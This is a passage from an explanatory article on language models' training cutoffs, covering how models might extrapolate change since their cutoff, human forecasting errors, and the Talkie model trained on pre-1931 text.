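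The evidence supports the first view for direct questions, where the user names the subject and someone has already published the answer. The second view is more convincing for long tasks and for anything that depends on carefully assessing something new. For a fair test, researchers could give successive models the same long tasks, with search on, a fixed number of months after each model's cutoff. They could then count the outdated assumptions in the finished work and see whether the number falls with each new model.

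### Estimating what has changed since the cutoff

A model could also estimate what has probably changed since its cutoff without looking anything up. It would need the current date, the date of its information and some idea of how fast the subject changes.

Epoch AI's trend line shows how much this could help. Epoch fitted it to records up to 9 June 2026, so a model with a June cutoff could in principle have made the same forecast. The line gives 168 for 12 November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 had just scored 174, at the top of that range. The forecast was six points too low, but a model that assumed nothing had changed since June would have been 12 points too low.

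The starting point matters as much as the rate. Training data contains little text about the last months before a cutoff, so the best score such a model has learned might be GPT-5.2 Pro's 155, from December 2025. If the model treats 155 as the record at its June cutoff and adds growth from then on, it arrives at 160 for November. If it adds eleven months of growth from December instead, it arrives at 168. A model should therefore extrapolate from the date of its evidence, not from its cutoff.

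Human forecasters have made both errors, starting from outdated figures and underestimating growth. In an AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI notes that the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and that about $6.4 billion would have been right for the end of that year. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the shortfall came from underestimating growth. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold.

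Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, had a similar experience with task lengths. In January 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By 5 March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means 40 hours, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, and a forecast of no change since January would have been too low by a factor of eight, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

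Extrapolation suits these cases because they all involve quantities that were rising quickly. It helps much less with names. There, as with most facts, it should change how confident a model is but not its answer. If a company's chief executive has an even chance of leaving within a year, a model with year-old knowledge should be less sure of the name it learned, but that name is still more likely to be right than any particular successor's. The model should give the old name with a warning that it may be out of date, or look up the current one.

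The main danger is that the model will invent developments and report them as news. If a company is 90% likely to have released a new system by now, and the model has a 40% chance of guessing its name and a 50% chance of guessing its price, a claim that gives both details has only an 18% chance of being true. Yet it sounds better informed than saying only that the company has probably released a new system. Models already give wrong answers when they lack information, as GPT-OSS-120B did for events it had not learned about. A model can also apply a real change too widely, as Kimi K3 did when it moved Vietnamese wards that the reform had not changed.

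A developer could reduce this risk by training a model to estimate how much has changed without specifying what changed. The model might answer that the best systems are probably well ahead of those in its training data and that it can't name them. An agent could also use the estimate to decide which assumptions to look up first, and a wrong guess would then lead only to an unnecessary search.

### A model with a cutoff of 1930

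Talkie is an extreme case of a model with old knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained this model, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

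Researchers gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how poorly it predicted the text. Its prediction error was higher for events after 1930 than for earlier ones. The error rose most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. The stale-share formula also levels off, because once most of what can change has changed, further years add little. But part of the error may come from new words and a modern style of writing, so the levelling off is only weak evidence about how facts change.

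Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the range of subjects in the old text and from scanning errors. In their experiments, a model trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, so knowledge that is almost a century out of date does not prevent a model from using language or numbers well.

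They also tested whether models trained on old text could learn something entirely new from their input. They showed several of these models example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. One model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did slightly better, but all did far worse than models trained on the web. Search has a similar limit when a subject is very new to a model, because a retrieved page usually describes what has changed, for readers who already know the background.

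Researchers can check Talkie's extrapolations against what happened after 1930, but some later text slipped through their filters. Talkie learned from this text about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If it predicted a second world war, researchers could not be sure whether it was extrapolating or repeating what was in its training data. Its post-training also introduced modern habits, because Claude models judged its answers and held practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the style of online lists.
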